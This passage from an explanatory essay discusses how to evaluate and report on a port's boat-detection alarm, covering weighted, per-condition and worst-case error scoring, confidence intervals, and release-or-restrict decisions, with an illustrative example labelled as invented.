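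*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, neurocat, 2023) defines the probability of damage as the chance that an attack succeeds and nobody detects it. If 80% of attacks on the port's alarm succeed and lookouts notice a quarter of those, the probability is 80% × 75%, or 60%. To estimate it, Klemenc and Trittenbach run several attacks on each input and select the smallest change that succeeds, which they assume people are less likely to notice. This assumption is reasonable for faint pixel changes but less so for a printed patch, which could be large and still pass for advertising.

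In *RMF*, their work on autonomous vehicles, Schröder and Breier (2024) couldn't reduce an attacker's effort to one number, and they recommend reading four values separately. The port's report should likewise give the attacker's access, budget and number of attempts beside the success rate, and keep all of these out of the weather average.

### A single score, a table or the worst condition

Suppose a rival supplier offers another alarm. Its error rates, also invented, are more even:

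| | Clear | Rain | Night | Fog | Weighted by share | Plain mean | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current alarm | 4% | 9% | 15% | 30% | 7.15% | 14.5% | 30% |
| Rival alarm | 7% | 9% | 11% | 14% | 8.05% | 10.25% | 14% |

The current alarm does better on the weighted score, while the rival does better on the plain mean and in the worst condition. If 5 percentage points of the weight move from clear weather to fog, the weighted scores become almost equal, at 8.45% and 8.40%.

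A weighted score is the right basis for forecasting the total number of errors, and it lets a buyer compare many models quickly. In a weighted score, good results in one condition offset bad results in another. That is reasonable for staff time lost to false alarms, but hard to justify when the model misses a crew adrift in fog. There is little reason to use the plain mean here, since no port has equal amounts of all four conditions.

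A table of results by condition avoids this trade-off, and a foggier port can weight the results by how often each condition occurs there. Herd and colleagues show how a single figure can hide poor results in one condition. Their detector found 65% of the people in a large set of driving images, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Weighting the conditions also gave 65% overall, with about 21 times as much uncertainty by the paper's measure. The paper treats the foggy condition mainly as one with too little data. But unless most of those 22 people appear in just a few images, the 95% interval is about 10–43%, well below 65%. The weakness of a table is that it leaves the decision open, so a supplier can point to the best row and a critic to the worst.

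A worst-condition rule scores a model by its highest error rate in any condition. It needs no weights, so it is attractive when each condition's share of deployment is unknown or when an error in any condition could kill someone. But it is very sensitive to chance. If ten conditions all have a true error rate of 10% and the tester scores 100 inputs in each, the highest measured rate will typically be about 15%. The driving images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so a strict worst-condition rule would have given the detector a 100% error rate from that one truck.

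The rules can be combined. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* uses a weighted score and a separate minimum for critical conditions, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives no total if testers confirm a critical safety violation or lack critical evidence. For the port, it is probably sensible to first set a limit on missed boats in each condition, then reject any alarm that exceeds a limit, and then use the weighted loss to choose among the rest.

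### Release, restrict, test more or reject

Before testing, the port set maximum error rates of 10% overall and 20% in each condition, and required the upper end of each 95% interval to be within these limits. The upper end is 8.6% overall and 18.5% at night, so the current alarm passes on both. It clearly fails in fog, where the whole interval, from 25.5% to 34.5%, is above the 20% limit.

| Decision | Results that support it |
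|---|---|
| Release | every condition meets its mark, and field data support the simulated results |
| Restrict | the failures lie in conditions that staff can recognise and cover in another way |
| Collect more data | an interval includes the pass mark, or an important condition has no realistic test |
| Reject | the model fails in common conditions, or nobody can tell when it is about to fail |

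The port should restrict the alarm to the three conditions other than fog, where the error rate is 5.65/95, or about 5.9%. That rate holds only if the visibility sensor detects every foggy clip. If it misses a third of them, the rate rises to about 6.4%.

Under the restriction, the port could still keep the alarm on and add lookouts. If a lookout alone would miss half the boats in fog, the lookout and the alarm together might miss only a quarter, so the port would be better off with both. It would lose that advantage if the lookouts became less watchful because they trusted the alarm. The port could check for this by timing how quickly they spot a test boat with the alarm on and off.

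Comparisons like this can also help justify the pass marks. Dong and colleagues describe a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the British principle that remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under the French rule, the port would compare the alarm with its current lookouts. Under the British one, it would also have to consider whether a cheap improvement, such as a thermal camera, would prevent many of the remaining misses.

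Besides the technical records needed to repeat the tests, the report on which the port bases its decision must state:

- what one input is, what counts as an error, and the cost given to each kind of error
- the share of each condition, where that figure came from, and how the total changes under other plausible shares
- the number of inputs and errors in each condition, with an interval, and whether the inputs were real or simulated
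- how well the simulated results matched field data
- the conditions that nobody tested, and roughly how common they are
- the results of attacks, with the attacker's access and budget
- the pass marks, the date on which the port set them, and any that the model missed
- the decision, the person responsible for it, and any restrictions on use
- the date or change after which the results no longer apply

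For the last item, Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and tying it to the exact configuration tested, so that a change invalidates only the results that depend on what changed. If the port replaces its cameras, it has to repeat the image tests but can keep its count of foggy days.
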